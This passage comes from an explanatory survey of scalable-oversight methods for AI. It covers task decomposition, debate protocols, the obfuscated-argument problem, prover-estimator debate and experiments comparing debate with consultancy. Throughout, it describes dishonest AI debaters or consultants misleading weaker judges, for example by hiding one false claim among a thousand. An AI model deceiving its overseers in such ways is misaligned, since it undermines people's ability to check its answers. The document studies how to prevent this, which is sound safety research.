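Defenders of decomposition reply that these faults come from particular ways of splitting a question. The manager can add a sub-question about how acidity affects the dose. Wu and colleagues gave their model summaries of earlier sections as context, and they suggest that a model could learn where to split instead of following a fixed rule. Ought expected larger trees and written rebuttals to capture more nuance. Christiano and colleagues add that splitting can be inefficient as long as it helps, and that organisations often achieve far more than individuals. Copies of a model should be easier to coordinate than employees, since they have no careers or office politics. The final model learns to answer directly, without splitting, and may learn to consider the problem as a whole.

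These replies are reasonable, but they don't remove the difficulty. The manager can ask how acidity affects the dose only if someone suspects that it matters, and a person who needs advice on corrosion may not suspect it. A model that has learned to consider the problem as a whole might give better answers, but nobody could then check them by following its sub-questions. Organisations show that splitting works for many tasks, but the inductive argument holds only if it works for every part of the task at hand. One part that is hard to split can spoil the answer. Bowkis and colleagues think it is unclear whether decomposition and similar methods work for the hard-to-supervise research tasks they consider.

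For tasks that are hard to split into parts, *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (2025) proposes dividing the judging among specialists. Each specialist sees the whole question and rules out answers that are wrong by the standards of their own field, and the model trains on these rejections. Given five plans, a corrosion chemist might reject one and a pipe engineer another, although neither could say which plan is best. But each specialist can detect only faults within their own field, so both might miss a fault that comes from how the chemistry and the pipes interact.

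## Debate: the rules, and why lying should lose

Decomposition requires people to check every part of an answer, but in a debate they check only one, and an opposing model's job is to find the one that matters. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed debate in *AI safety via debate* (2018) as a way to train models on questions whose answers a judge cannot check alone. Debate extends the use of critics by letting the models criticise each other's critiques until the judge can decide.

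### The rules of the game

The simplest version has two models and a human judge:

1. Both models receive the same question.
2. Each model gives an answer. The two answers may be the same.
3. The models take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
4. The judge reads the debate and picks a winner, for instance the model that made the most useful true statement.
5. Training rewards each model for winning, and the two rewards always add up to the same constant. If one model's chance of winning rises to 70 percent, the other's falls to 30.

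The constant-sum reward discourages the models from cooperating against the judge. If a developer rewarded both models whenever both seemed honest, they could both earn the reward by agreeing on a falsehood. When only one can win, each gains by exposing the other's mistakes.

Each model chooses its own answer, so neither has to defend a false one, as a lawyer or a student debater sometimes must. A developer can have a model debate a copy of itself, which keeps the two sides about equally strong. AlphaZero reached superhuman strength at the board game Go by playing against itself, and a novice who could not have judged its moves can still count the score at the end.

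Debate is a training method, so the manager of the water utility would not normally have to judge debates. After training, a model can give just its opening answer. Irving and colleagues suggest that, as in ordinary RLHF, a reward model could judge most of the debates during training.

### A debate about lead pipes

Suppose the manager judges a debate, and Plan A, which adds phosphate, is the better plan. One debater recommends Plan A and the other Plan B. The Plan B debater says that phosphate coats pipes properly only if the water's pH, a measure of acidity, is between about 7.2 and 7.8, and that the town's water is too acidic. The manager doesn't know enough chemistry to assess this and might well reject Plan A.

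The Plan A debater accepts the range but says the water leaves the treatment plant with a pH of 7.5. The Plan B debater replies that the water becomes more acidic on its way to the older streets. When the Plan A debater denies this, the Plan B debater has to name a place and a time, and says that the water at a tap on Mill Street measured 6.6 last August. The manager opens the utility's records, finds a reading of 7.4, and rules for Plan A.

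The manager never checked whether phosphate needs that pH range. Both debaters accepted the claim, and the Plan A debater would have had good reason to challenge it if it were false. A judge can therefore skip checking an unchallenged claim, as long as the opponent would have noticed an error in it.

Debates can be short because they follow a single line of argument. If every statement allowed three sensible replies, a six-turn debate could take 729 different courses, but the judge reads only one of them. Keeping to one line requires a strict rule against changing the subject. Irving and colleagues give the example of a debate about where to go on holiday, in which one model suggests Alaska and the other Bali. The first may object that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali. If it responds by suggesting Hawaii, it should lose, because it hasn't answered the claim that Bali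 is better than Alaska.

Some questions have no record to look up, such as what the river will contain in eight years. Irving and colleagues want judges to reward a model that admits ignorance and successfully argues that the ignorance is justified. The judge has to be fairly strict, since debate would be useless if a model could always win by arguing that nobody can be certain of anything.

### Why lying should lose

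The proposal depends on the assumption that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". A liar has to keep a false claim consistent with everything the judge might look up, but the opponent needs to find only one inconsistency.

Suppose a debater with the true answer beats a debater with a false one with probability h, and two truthful debaters, or two liars, each win half the time. Against a truthful opponent, switching from a lie to the truth changes a debater's chance of winning from 1 − h to ½. Against a liar, it changes the chance from ½ to h. The gain is h − ½ in both cases, so if h is above ½, training favours the truth whatever the opponent does.

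In ordinary approval training, an adviser can gain by making its errors more convincing, even if the judge still prefers correct answers. In this simple debate game, a debater gains nothing from a more convincing lie unless the lie wins more than half of its debates against the truth. But if the truth's win rate, h, falls below one half, training favours lying as consistently as it favours honesty when h is above one half.

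Real debaters have more than two options, including half-truths and honest mistakes. Irving and colleagues therefore state their hope in terms of a Nash equilibrium, where neither player can do better by changing strategy alone. They hope that in every equilibrium, both models try to tell the truth as convincingly as possible. But training might not reach an equilibrium. Two models that become honest could forget how to expose lies because they no longer meet any, which would leave each vulnerable if the other started lying again.

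The economists Paul Milgrom and John Roberts studied a similar situation in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (1986), in which a decision maker depends on reports from people with a stake in the decision. A buyer who hears only from the seller should assume the worst about anything the seller leaves out. But if there are several parties with sufficiently opposed interests, competition between them can lead even a naive decision maker to the right choice. The parties in this model can withhold facts but cannot misstate them. AI debaters can lie, so debate needs the further assumption that their opponents can refute the lies.

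Whether they can depends on the judge. People tend to accept an argument because they already believe its conclusion, which psychologists call belief bias. If the manager firmly believes that phosphate is dangerous, a debater may be unable to correct that belief in a few short statements. Irving and colleagues suggest training judges, selecting better ones, or taking a majority vote. They also propose asking judges for their opinion after each statement. If the judge's opinion still changes after each of the last few statements, the debate has not settled the question. The later formal model in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) defines debate error as the gap between a debate's outcome and the true answer, but does not analyse the judge's role in detail.

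### What a judge with limited time can settle

Irving and colleagues support their proposal with an analogy from complexity theory, the branch of computer science that classifies problems by the time or memory needed to solve them. They replace the human judge with a program that always finishes in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. What this judge can settle depends on who is helping:

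| Help for the judge | What the judge can settle | Class |
|---|---|---|
| None | Questions that a fast program can answer | P |
| One adviser | Questions with a solution that is easy to check | NP |
| Two opposing advisers, one statement each | Whether some proposal survives every objection | Σ₂P |
| Two opposing advisers, many turns | Questions that need limited memory but perhaps enormous time | PSPACE |

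A large sudoku is an NP problem. Filling it in may take a very long time, but if an adviser presents a completed grid, the judge can quickly check every row, column and box. One adviser is less useful for deciding whether a move wins a game of Go, because the answer depends on every possible reply. Two perfect players can settle the question by playing the game to the end while the judge checks the rules and counts the score.

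Let H(q, x) be the judge's verdict on question q after seeing statement x. With one adviser, the answer is yes if there is an x for which H(q, x) is yes. With an opponent, the answer is yes if there is an x for which H(q, x, y) is yes for every reply y. Each further turn adds another "there is" or "for every". If the number of turns can grow polynomially with the length of the question, optimal debaters can settle every problem in PSPACE.

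Counting prime numbers shows how a debate can reduce a huge question to one the judge can check. Suppose one debater, the proposer, claims that there are 78,500 primes up to one million, when there are 78,498. The proposer must also say how many lie in each half of the range. The true figures are 41,538 and 36,960, so if the proposer's figures add up to 78,500, at least one of them is wrong. The other debater, the challenger, points to a wrong half, and the proposer has to split that half in the same way. After about 20 rounds only one number remains, and the judge checks whether it is prime. A range a million times longer would need only about 20 more rounds.

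The theorem assumes that the debaters can compute anything, however long it takes. The challenger has to know which half contains the error, and that may be much harder than knowing the total is wrong. The theorem also replaces the human judge with a fixed rule that never misunderstands a statement. Irving and colleagues describe it as an analogy. They wonder whether someone could judge a dispute over one line of a proof thousands of pages long without knowing what most of its terms mean.

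### A test with handwritten digits

The 2018 paper includes one small experiment on MNIST, a standard collection of images of handwritten digits. The two debaters saw the whole image, and the judge, a small neural network, saw only the pixels they revealed. At the start, one debater committed to the correct digit and the other to a false one. They then took turns revealing one non-black pixel at a time, for a total of four or six. The judge chose the claimed digit that better fitted those pixels.

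| | Four pixels | Six pixels |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's accuracy with random pixels | 48.2% | 59.4% |
| Honest debater wins, liar commits to a digit | 85.2% | 88.9% |
| Honest debater wins, liar does not commit | 59.7% | 74.4% |

Commitment mattered because it prevented the liar from adapting its story to the pixels already revealed. The improvement did not come from the liar choosing a weak lie, since with commitment the honest debater got credit for an image only if it could beat all nine possible false digits.

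Most of the successful lies claimed that the digit was an 8 or a 9, probably because the rules barred debaters from revealing black pixels. The judge was easy to persuade that a 5 was an 8, for example, because the honest debater could not point to a black area where an 8 would have a white stroke. An honest debater can therefore lose when the rules exclude the evidence that would refute a lie.

The debaters could not lie about a pixel, much like the interested parties in the model by Milgrom and Roberts, so the liar could mislead the judge only by choosing which pixels to show. The debaters had no training in debate. A search program with direct access to the judge picked each pixel after simulating 10,000 continuations. The experiment therefore tested nearly optimal play in a game without language.

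Irving and colleagues also built a website where people debated whether a hidden photograph showed a cat or a dog. The debaters could say anything but reveal only one pixel each. In informal games, the honest player usually won if both players understood the game. Formal experiments with reading questions and trained debaters came later.

### Obfuscated arguments

Researchers at OpenAI began testing debate with human debaters and judges in 2019. In *Writeup*, Barnes, Christiano and colleagues describe a search for ways to get correct answers from experts when the evaluator isn't an expert. Dishonest debaters avoided precise answers and used ambiguous words, so the researchers changed the rules. One important addition was cross-examination, which lets a debater question an earlier copy of its opponent. For example, a debater might say that "the old streets" have no lead pipes, and later need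 the phrase to mean different streets. The opponent can ask a copy from when the debater made the statement which streets it meant. The copy doesn't know how the debate continued, so it can't adjust its answer to fit the later argument.

The researchers then found a problem they could not fix, which *Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) calls the obfuscated argument problem. A dishonest debater can give a long argument that both debaters know is wrong, even though neither can find the faulty step.

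Suppose that Plan A will actually fail. Both models can predict this from patterns in data from thousands of other towns, but neither can explain why. The dishonest debater argues for Plan A with two claims:

- The phosphate coating will survive hot summers.
- If the coating survives hot summers, lead will stay below the limit.

If the conclusion is false, exactly one of these claims is false. If the coating survives, it is the second, because in logic an "if" statement is false only when its first part is true and its second part is false. Otherwise, it is the first. But neither model knows whether the coating will survive.

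The dishonest debater can now support each claim with two more of the same kind. Barnes and Christiano use formal logic to show that only one claim at the bottom level is false, however many times the debater repeats this. After ten rounds, that is one false claim among 1,024, so a few spot checks are unlikely to find it.

The honest debater can only say that there must be a mistake somewhere, but a dishonest debater can say the same about a sound argument with 1,024 claims. If the judge accepts long arguments unless someone finds a flaw, liars can win by hiding their errors well. If the judge instead rejects them whenever the opponent insists there is a flaw, honest debaters lose with sound arguments, so neither rule favors honesty.

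A debater can know that an argument is wrong without being able to find the error. RSA-2048, for example, is a 617-digit product of two large primes. A computer can quickly establish that it isn't prime, but finding the two factors is vastly harder. A liar can claim that it is prime, divide the range of possible factors into intervals, and assert that no interval contains a factor. Both debaters know that this is false, but finding a wrong interval would bring them close to factoring the number. Barnes and Christiano do not expect this particular trick to defeat debate, because an honest debater might convince the judge that searching for factors is a suspicious way to answer the question.

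The researchers were more worried by their physics questions, where the bad arguments looked much like good ones. As far as they could tell, a dishonest debater could construct an obfuscated argument for every question they had been studying. Honest arguments were also long, and one mistake could often undermine them. Two honest arguments already had about 30 claims each when the researchers had worked out less than half of them. Judges often had to be at least 99 percent confident to favour the honest debater on the smallest claims, which the researchers thought was probably unreasonable to expect.

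The evidence is limited because the debaters were people and, according to the discussion below the post, nobody had systematically tested whether other experts could find the flaws. Still, the problem affects a large class of knowledge. Experts often know things from long experience but can't write a complete argument that a layperson could check, and models learn from patterns in data too. Barnes and Christiano conclude that debate may be trustworthy only for arguments that are small enough to search for flaws, or robust enough to survive a few errors. They expect the same limitation to affect iterated amplification.

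### Reply one: write out the whole argument

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, avoid the problem by requiring the proposer to write out its complete argument. The basic procedure is simple:

1. The proposer writes every step of the argument, making each step small enough for a person to judge.
2. The challenger points to one step that it says is wrong.
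3. The judge checks only that step. If it is correct, the proposer wins, and otherwise the challenger wins.

An honest challenger can now go through the argument and find the error, because each step is easy to assess. The honest debater wins even against a liar with unlimited computing power. If the argument has T steps, the honest debater needs computation roughly proportional to T log T, and the number of human judgements is the same however long the argument is. "Doubly efficient" means that both the honest debater's work and the judge's work stay manageable.

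Human judgements vary, so the paper also covers arguments in which people would approve a step only with some probability. In its example, a model reviews studies of whether caffeine helps students learn and must exclude those with clear flaws. The proposer might predict that three quarters of people would call a particular study clearly flawed. If the challenger disputes this, human raters judge the study, and the proposer wins if the share who call it clearly flawed is close enough to three quarters.

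This version is efficient only if small changes in people's answers have a limited effect on the conclusion. The paper measures this effect with a number K. If the probabilities of people's answers change by at most one percentage point, the probability of the final answer can change by at most K points. The number of human judgements needed grows with K² but doesn't depend on the length of the argument.

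A constant number of human answers can still be very large. In the published procedure with K = 1, the judge must detect an error of one part in 600 in the predicted probability, and the formula requires about 20 million human answers to the disputed question. The constants seem to suit the proof rather than practical use.

The theorem also takes human judgement as its standard of truth. If most raters wrongly believe a study is sound, the proposer wins by predicting their mistake. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open whether debate can still work when judges answer some questions wrongly. They assume the models can predict human judgements very accurately.

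The most restrictive requirement is that the proposer must write everything out. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, a post about the paper, points out that a model may solve a problem in a few steps that people cannot judge, while a version they can judge is far too long. Suppose the model needs 1,000 steps, and each expands into 1,000 steps that a person could check, so the full argument has a million steps. The debaters could expand only the disputed step, which would require 2,000 steps. But then the challenger has to know which of the original steps to dispute, and obfuscated arguments become possible again.

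The post explores one remedy, in which the challenger tests whether the proposer can answer the kind of question its argument depends on. In the example with large numbers, the challenger could multiply two primes and ask a fresh copy of the proposer to factor the result. If the copy cannot, there is little reason to trust the proposer's claims about which intervals contain factors. This only works if the challenger can create test questions that have known answers and look just like the real ones. For some problems, creating such questions is as hard as solving the problem itself, and the researchers did not find a general method.

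### Reply two: let the opponent be uncertain

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, changed what the opponent has to do. It no longer has to find the faulty step, and can instead give a probability for each one. The two debaters have different roles:

1. The prover answers a question, and the estimator gives a probability for the answer.
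2. The prover supports its answer with a few sub-claims.
3. The estimator gives probabilities for the sub-claims, including how likely they are to be true or false together.
4. The prover chooses one sub-claim and says whether the estimator's probability for it is too high or too low. The next round is about that sub-claim.
5. In the last round, a person judges a claim that is small enough to check.

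In each round, the rules compare the estimator's new probabilities with its earlier one. If they are inconsistent, the prover can earn a reward for having predicted the direction of the error. In the last round, the human verdict replaces the new probabilities.

Suppose the prover supports a false conclusion with four sub-claims, one of which is false, and neither model knows which. The estimator can give each sub-claim a 75 percent chance of being true and still consistently reject the conclusion, because it expects exactly one to be wrong. The prover will probably choose a true sub-claim, for which the estimate is only 25 points too low. If the prover hides the error among four more sub-claims in the next round, the estimate will typically be about 6 points off. A lying prover now has to find a serious mistake in the estimates, and it gets little reward if it cannot.

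The paper proves that for any prover strategy, some estimator keeps the prover's expected reward low if the prover's answers are often wrong. This estimator needs only moderately more computation than the prover, as long as each round has few sub-claims. The upper limit on its computation grows about eightfold with each extra sub-claim in a round.

An honest prover needs stronger conditions. It must know whether each sub-claim that could come up is correct, and its argument must be stable. An argument is stable if, when each sub-claim has a probability of at most ε of being wrong, the conclusion has a probability of at most ρ × ε of being wrong, where ρ is fairly small.

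Suppose that two thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works, and someone concludes that most studies support it. To overturn this conclusion, a quarter of the favourable studies would have to be wrong. If that quarter is chosen at random, each favourable study has a 25 percent chance of being wrong, but the conclusion certainly fails, so ρ is 4. In a proof with 100 steps, all of which must be right, one wrong step overturns the conclusion. If that step is chosen at random, each step has only a 1 percent chance of being wrong, so ρ is 100.

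Without stability, a dishonest estimator could be badly wrong about the conclusion while being only slightly wrong about each sub-claim, and the prover would receive too little reward for pointing this out. The procedure therefore requires stability, which means it rejects some correct arguments. False arguments that are unstable don't win either, so the procedure remains safe in that sense. But the manager might never receive good advice that depends on a long, delicate chain of reasoning about chemistry, even if both models identify it as correct. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest using machine-checked proofs for mathematical claims and this kind of debate for claims that rest on many pieces of uncertain evidence.

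The first version of the paper defined stability using the wrong kind of probability, which caused an error in the main theorem. Three researchers who later joined as authors found and corrected the mistake, and the revised version appeared in July 2026.

Even for stable arguments, training could require many debates. The number needed for a useful training signal grows in proportion to ρ raised to the number of rounds, so with a ρ of 4, it is on the order of a thousand for five rounds and a million for ten. The proof also shows only that a suitable estimator exists. It constructs one using the true answers, which a developer would not have, so experiments are needed to test whether ordinary training can find one.

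Like the 2023 theorem, this one assumes that the human verdict in the last round is correct. It also gives no guarantee about any particular debate. The rewards favour correct answers on average, so they can shape a model during training, but a judge watching one debate may still be unable to tell who is right. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave systematic human errors to future work. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) cites a theoretical result that such errors can let dishonest debaters win, although a diverse jury may reduce the risk.

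### How little the judge has to read

A debate may be very long even if the judge checks only one step. In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) ask how much of the debate the judge has to read. They define debate query complexity as the smallest number of bits (yes-or-no symbols) that a judge must inspect to decide correctly.

A calculation made up of a million simple operations, each with two inputs and one output, shows why the judge can read so few bits. One debater writes down the result of every operation. The other gives the number of an operation that it says is wrong, which takes about 20 bits because 2²⁰ is roughly a million. The judge reads that number and checks the operation's output against its two inputs, which adds three bits for a total of about 23. For a calculation with m operations, the judge reads at most log₂(m) + 3 bits, so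 doubling the length of the calculation adds only one bit.

The paper proves that the judge can decide any problem in PSPACE by inspecting only a logarithmic number of bits. The judge cannot do much better when the answer depends on every bit of the input. For a million-bit input, the judge must then inspect at least about 20 bits, and choosing bits at random would save at most about three. This count grows with the input, unlike the constant number of human judgements in the 2023 result, because it includes reading where the alleged error is.

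This is a large saving, but it does not solve the problem of obfuscated arguments, because the theorem assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power and so the honest one can always find the error. Brown-Cohen and colleagues list limited debaters and questions about human values as open problems. Their judge also follows an exact rule, whereas a person usually can't judge a claim about corrosion from 23 isolated bits and may need to read several pages to understand what it means.

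In the theorems, the judge can rule correctly after checking one tiny step and still have no idea why the conclusion is true. This falls short of the hope, described in *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, that debate would end with the human fully understanding why an answer is correct. A correct verdict may be enough to train a model, but a manager who has to defend Plan A at a board meeting would also want to understand the reasons for it.

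### Doing without an opponent

All of these methods need an opponent that is able and willing to expose a lie. In *How to Avoid Debate*, Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) question whether developers can count on such an opponent, and study how a judge could check a single model instead. Complexity theorists have known since the early 1990s that a single adviser can convince a fast judge of the answer to any PSPACE problem if the judge asks well-chosen random questions. But that method needs an exact mathematical description of the whole calculation, and no such description exists for steps that depend on human judgement.

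Chen and colleagues show that one model can be enough if the conclusion is robust, meaning it stays the same when a small fraction of the human judgements change. The judge can then use spot checks. In one version of their method, the number of human judgements needed is proportional to 1/ε, where ε is the fraction of judgements that can be wrong without changing the conclusion. A conclusion that holds with errors in 5 percent of the judgements needs a fifth as many checks as one that holds with errors in 1 percent. No method of this kind can work for every calculation, because if a single wrong judgement could change the result, the judge would have to check them all.

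They suggest making conclusions more robust by rephrasing questions or by asking several people and taking the majority answer. As with decomposition, this doesn't correct mistakes that most people share.

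## Debate tested with human and model judges

The theorems about debate assume a judge who rules correctly on the last step. Real judges misread arguments, lose patience and have their own opinions, so only experiments can show whether debate helps them find the truth. In most of the experiments described here, the debaters were either people or language models that were told to argue for an answer but not trained to win debates.

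### Consultancy, the usual comparison

A judge who does well after a debate might have done equally well with a single adviser. To find out, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, introduced a comparison condition called consultancy:

1. The judge receives a question with two possible answers, one right and one wrong.
2. Chance decides which answer the consultant must defend, and the judge does not know whether it is the right one.
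3. The consultant argues for that answer, and the judge can ask questions.
4. The judge decides which answer is right.

Michael and colleagues meant this as a worst case of RLHF, where no opponent exposes a model's errors. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that anyone deciding whether to accept one model's answer is in much the same position. That includes the water utility manager, who has only the assistant's four pages on Plan A to go on.

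Let t and f again be the shares of right and wrong answers that the judge accepts. Since the consultant defends the wrong answer half of the time,

accuracy = ½ + (t − f) / 2

A judge who believes every consultant therefore scores 50 percent. The factor t − f, which consultancy measures, matters for training because it also determines how much approval an adviser gains by being right.

### Results from 2022 to 2025

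In the first two studies, debate did not help human judges answer hard reading-comprehension questions. Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues gave judges one argument for each answer in *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (2022), then added counter-arguments in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022). Michael and colleagues later found a clear gain with human debaters, and Khan, Hughes and colleagues found one with language-model debaters in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024). *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024) extended the tests to mathematics, coding and logic, and *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) extended them to disputed claims about COVID-19.

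| Study | Judge | Debaters | Hidden from the judge | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parrish and colleagues, April 2022 | People with 90 seconds | People | Nothing, but no time to read the whole story | No gain from arguments |
| Parrish and colleagues, October 2022 | People with five minutes | People | Nothing, but no time to read the whole story | 72% right with arguments, 75% without |
| Michael and colleagues | People | People | The story | Debate 84%, consultancy 74% |
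| Michael and colleagues | People | GPT-4 | The story | Debate 78%, consultancy 80% |
| Khan and colleagues | People | Language models | The story | Debate 88%, consultancy 78%, unaided 60% |
| Khan and colleagues | Language models | Language models | The story | Debate 76%, consultancy 54%, unaided 48% |
| *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* | Weaker language models | Stronger language models | A text in some tasks, nothing in others | Better than consultancy, but mixed against answering directly when nothing was hidden |
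| *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* | People with mainstream or sceptical views | Language models | No story involved | More accurate than consultancy in both groups |

### What changes when the story is hidden

The judges in the 2022 experiments could look things up in the story but could not read all of it. In the first experiment, short quotations chosen by the writers made judges more accurate, but adding the arguments did not improve accuracy further, possibly because the two writers worked independently and neither argument exposed the other's flaws. The second experiment therefore added counter-arguments and more time. These changes didn't help either, so lack of time alone can't explain the early failures.

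Michael and colleagues did not give the judges the story, so they depended on the debaters for every fact about it. Most of the debaters came from New York University's debate team. Debaters could support their claims with short quotations, which the software marked as genuine, and the judge decided when to end the debate. On average, the judges saw only 3.5 percent of the story.

An analysis of the judges' mistakes suggests why an opponent helped. In 52 percent of the wrongly judged consultancies, the judge never got the key evidence out of a dishonest consultant. In a debate, the opponent can quote it. In 46 percent of the wrongly judged debates, the honest debater had failed to make good use of important evidence. In about a third of the wrongly judged debates, the judge had stopped too early, either after one round or immediately after changing sides, before the other debater could reply.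 Better debaters and a compulsory extra round might prevent many of these mistakes.

GPT-4 did no better in debate than in consultancy, probably because it was bad at deceiving judges. Judges were right 87 percent of the time when it defended a wrong answer, compared with 74 percent when it defended a right one. It also repeated quotations and often failed to answer its opponent.

The judges' stated probabilities were less impressive than their accuracy. Judges gave a probability for each answer and scored log₂(p), where p was the probability they had assigned to the right answer, minus 0.05 for every extra round. A judge who immediately gave each answer 50 percent would score −1. The average score was better than that only in debates between people, at −0.89. It was −1.24 in consultancies with people and about −1.2 in both debates and consultancies with GPT-4.

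Khan and colleagues then varied how persuasive the debaters were. They had a model write several versions of each argument and kept the one that another model, which had not seen the story, rated most likely to convince the judge. In a tournament of 20 debaters, the more persuasive ones had a larger advantage when defending the right answer, and judges reached more accurate verdicts when copies of them debated each other. With consultants, by contrast, more persuasion made judges less accurate.

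Debate relies on the truth beating a lie more than half the time, so it is encouraging that the truth's advantage grew as the debaters in this experiment improved, even though the researchers selected arguments only for persuasiveness. However, the models' earlier training had encouraged honesty, so they may have had little practice at lying. Khan and colleagues acknowledge that the result might not hold for deceptive models.

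The contrast with consultancy may also be partly due to the judge accepting the consultant's answers too readily. One of the researchers from the 2023 study said in the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate* that the model judge accepted the consultant's answer about 90 percent of the time. A judge that accepted 94 percent of right answers and 86 percent of wrong ones would match that rate and score the reported 54 percent.

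Genuine quotations greatly improved model judges' accuracy. Khan and colleagues found that the judges were less accurate when they saw only the arguments than when they saw both arguments and quotations, and most accurate when they saw only the quotations. Together with the first result from 2022, this suggests that much of the benefit of debate comes from evidence the judge can trust. Khan and colleagues point out that without such evidence, a debater could invent a different story in which the wrong answer is correct.

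Longer exchanges did little to help the judges. Human judges were equally accurate whether or not they could ask the debaters questions, and model judges did best after one or two rounds.

### When the judge can see everything

In many real tasks, the judge has the same documents as the adviser but understands them less well. According to Carro and colleagues' summary of *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, when nothing was hidden from the judge, debate offered little benefit over having the judge model answer directly. It could even reduce accuracy if the judge was much weaker than the debaters or was the same model. Carro and colleagues suggest that debate may work best when the debaters are moderately more capable than the judge.

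Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, looked for a more precise condition under which debate helps. They used 976 programming problems and 120 logic puzzles that involve working out a rule from coloured grids. One model proposed a solution. A critic then decided whether it agreed and argued for its view, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was correct. The judge could see the whole problem and the proposed solution.

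Elasky and colleagues compared this with open consultancy, in which the proposer defends its own solution with no critic. They scored judges by macro-F1, which gives equal weight to performance on right and wrong solutions, so that judges could not score well by approving everything. Debate raised the score by 14 to 16 points for three of five pairs of models, although one of those gains fell to 7 points when the judge had simpler instructions. Debate had no measurable effect for the other two pairs.

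Debate helped where two things were true:

- The critic was better at telling right solutions from wrong ones than the judge was when it saw only the solution.
- The judge checked the critic's claims instead of merely summarising them.

A review of correct verdicts from the three successful pairs found that judges did their own checking in 91 to 100 percent of the full debates. For one unsuccessful pair, OpenAI's open models gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B, checking fell from 82 percent in consultancy to 31 percent in debate. The judge took the critic's disagreement as evidence in itself, even though the critic was no better than the judge at spotting errors.

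All the models were better at checking solutions than at producing them, so that advantage alone did not predict whether debate would help. The two conditions remain a hypothesis because there were only five pairs, and both conditions failed in the same pairs, so we can't tell how much each one matters. The manager could easily find a critic who knows more about corrosion, but would find it harder to meet the other condition, which is being able to check what the critic says.

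Where debate helped, it mainly stopped judges from accepting wrong solutions. The false positive rate fell by 7 to 10 points, while judges rejected correct solutions about as often as before. Nearly all of this benefit came from the critic's first statement. Verdicts after one critique matched those after a full debate in 94 to 99 percent of cases, so a developer could skip the later rounds. The experiment measured only the quality of verdicts, so longer debates might still be useful for training.

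### Judges who already have an opinion

Most judges of the fictional stories started close to 50–50, because they had no reason to favour either answer. A manager, by contrast, may have heard for years that phosphate is harmless, or that it isn't. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) reports that, outside debate, models persuaded unsure people equally well of truths and falsehoods, but had less success with falsehoods when people were already confident of the truth.

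*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* tested debate with judges who accepted or doubted the scientific consensus on COVID-19. Both groups were more accurate after debate than after consultancy, but the benefit was larger for judges with mainstream views. Mainstream judges who were wrong both before and after gained more confidence from consultancy than from debate.

Carro and colleagues asked people to choose between two claims about a scientific or technological subject that few people know well, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and choose again. Each copy had three turns of up to 100 words. In one example, the claims were that American policy on supersonic passenger aircraft in the 1970s was about exploratory research, and that it restricted an existing market. The second claim is correct, but a person who believes such aircraft never existed would think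 the first one is.

The five experiments with people had 507 participants in total. In the debate experiment, accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 percent, a statistically significant gain. In consultancy, it fell from 51.3 to 48.8 percent, which could easily be due to chance. Another group read a debate and then answered a different question on the same subject. They were right 58.4 percent of the time, which is similar to the main debate group's accuracy but not reliably better than guessing.

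The improvement after debate is evidence that debate helps judges, but its advantage over consultancy is less certain. The debate group started ten points lower and so had more room to improve. The reported percentages fit groups of about 92 people for debate and 80 for consultancy, and with so few people, the nine-point difference in final accuracy could be due to chance. Even after the debate, judges were wrong more than 40 percent of the time. Verdicts given with high confidence were more often right. When Carro and colleagues pooled the people who had read debates on the original question, 61 percent of all verdicts were right, compared with 74 percent of those given with at least 75 percent confidence.

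Model judges gave mixed results when they started from their own knowledge:

| Judge model | Before debate | After debate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

Only the rise for GPT-5.2 and the fall for Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, were statistically significant. Most of these models had probably been trained on the relevant facts, so the debate gave them little new information. In the hidden-story experiments, by contrast, model judges started with almost no information.

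The researchers also instructed model judges to hold a false general view. After debate, accuracy rose from 4 to 20 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro but fell from 13 to 8 percent for Claude Sonnet 4. These changes may reflect how the models follow instructions more than how they change their minds, because the instructions told them both to answer from the assigned perspective and to abandon it if they met a good enough reason.

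### Groups of judges

Having several judges vote on the same debate improves accuracy only if the debate leaves them right more than half the time. If three independent judges are each right 60 percent of the time, their majority is right about 65 percent of the time, but if each is right only 40 percent of the time, the majority is right about 35 percent of the time.

Carro and colleagues' results fit this pattern. When they combined individual verdicts into group votes, accuracy rose from 43.1 percent before debate to 62.5 percent after. Giving confident judges more weight raised these figures to 45.8 and 65.3 percent, the latter being the highest final accuracy for people in the study. These group results come from a reanalysis of existing answers, so they still need to be confirmed in a new experiment.

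In another experiment, discussing a debate after reading it barely changed people's accuracy. Those who discussed it in small groups with a neutral coordinator were 63 percent accurate before the discussion and 62 percent after. Accuracy rose from 54 to 57 percent among people who discussed the debate with two AI models, but the increase was not statistically significant.

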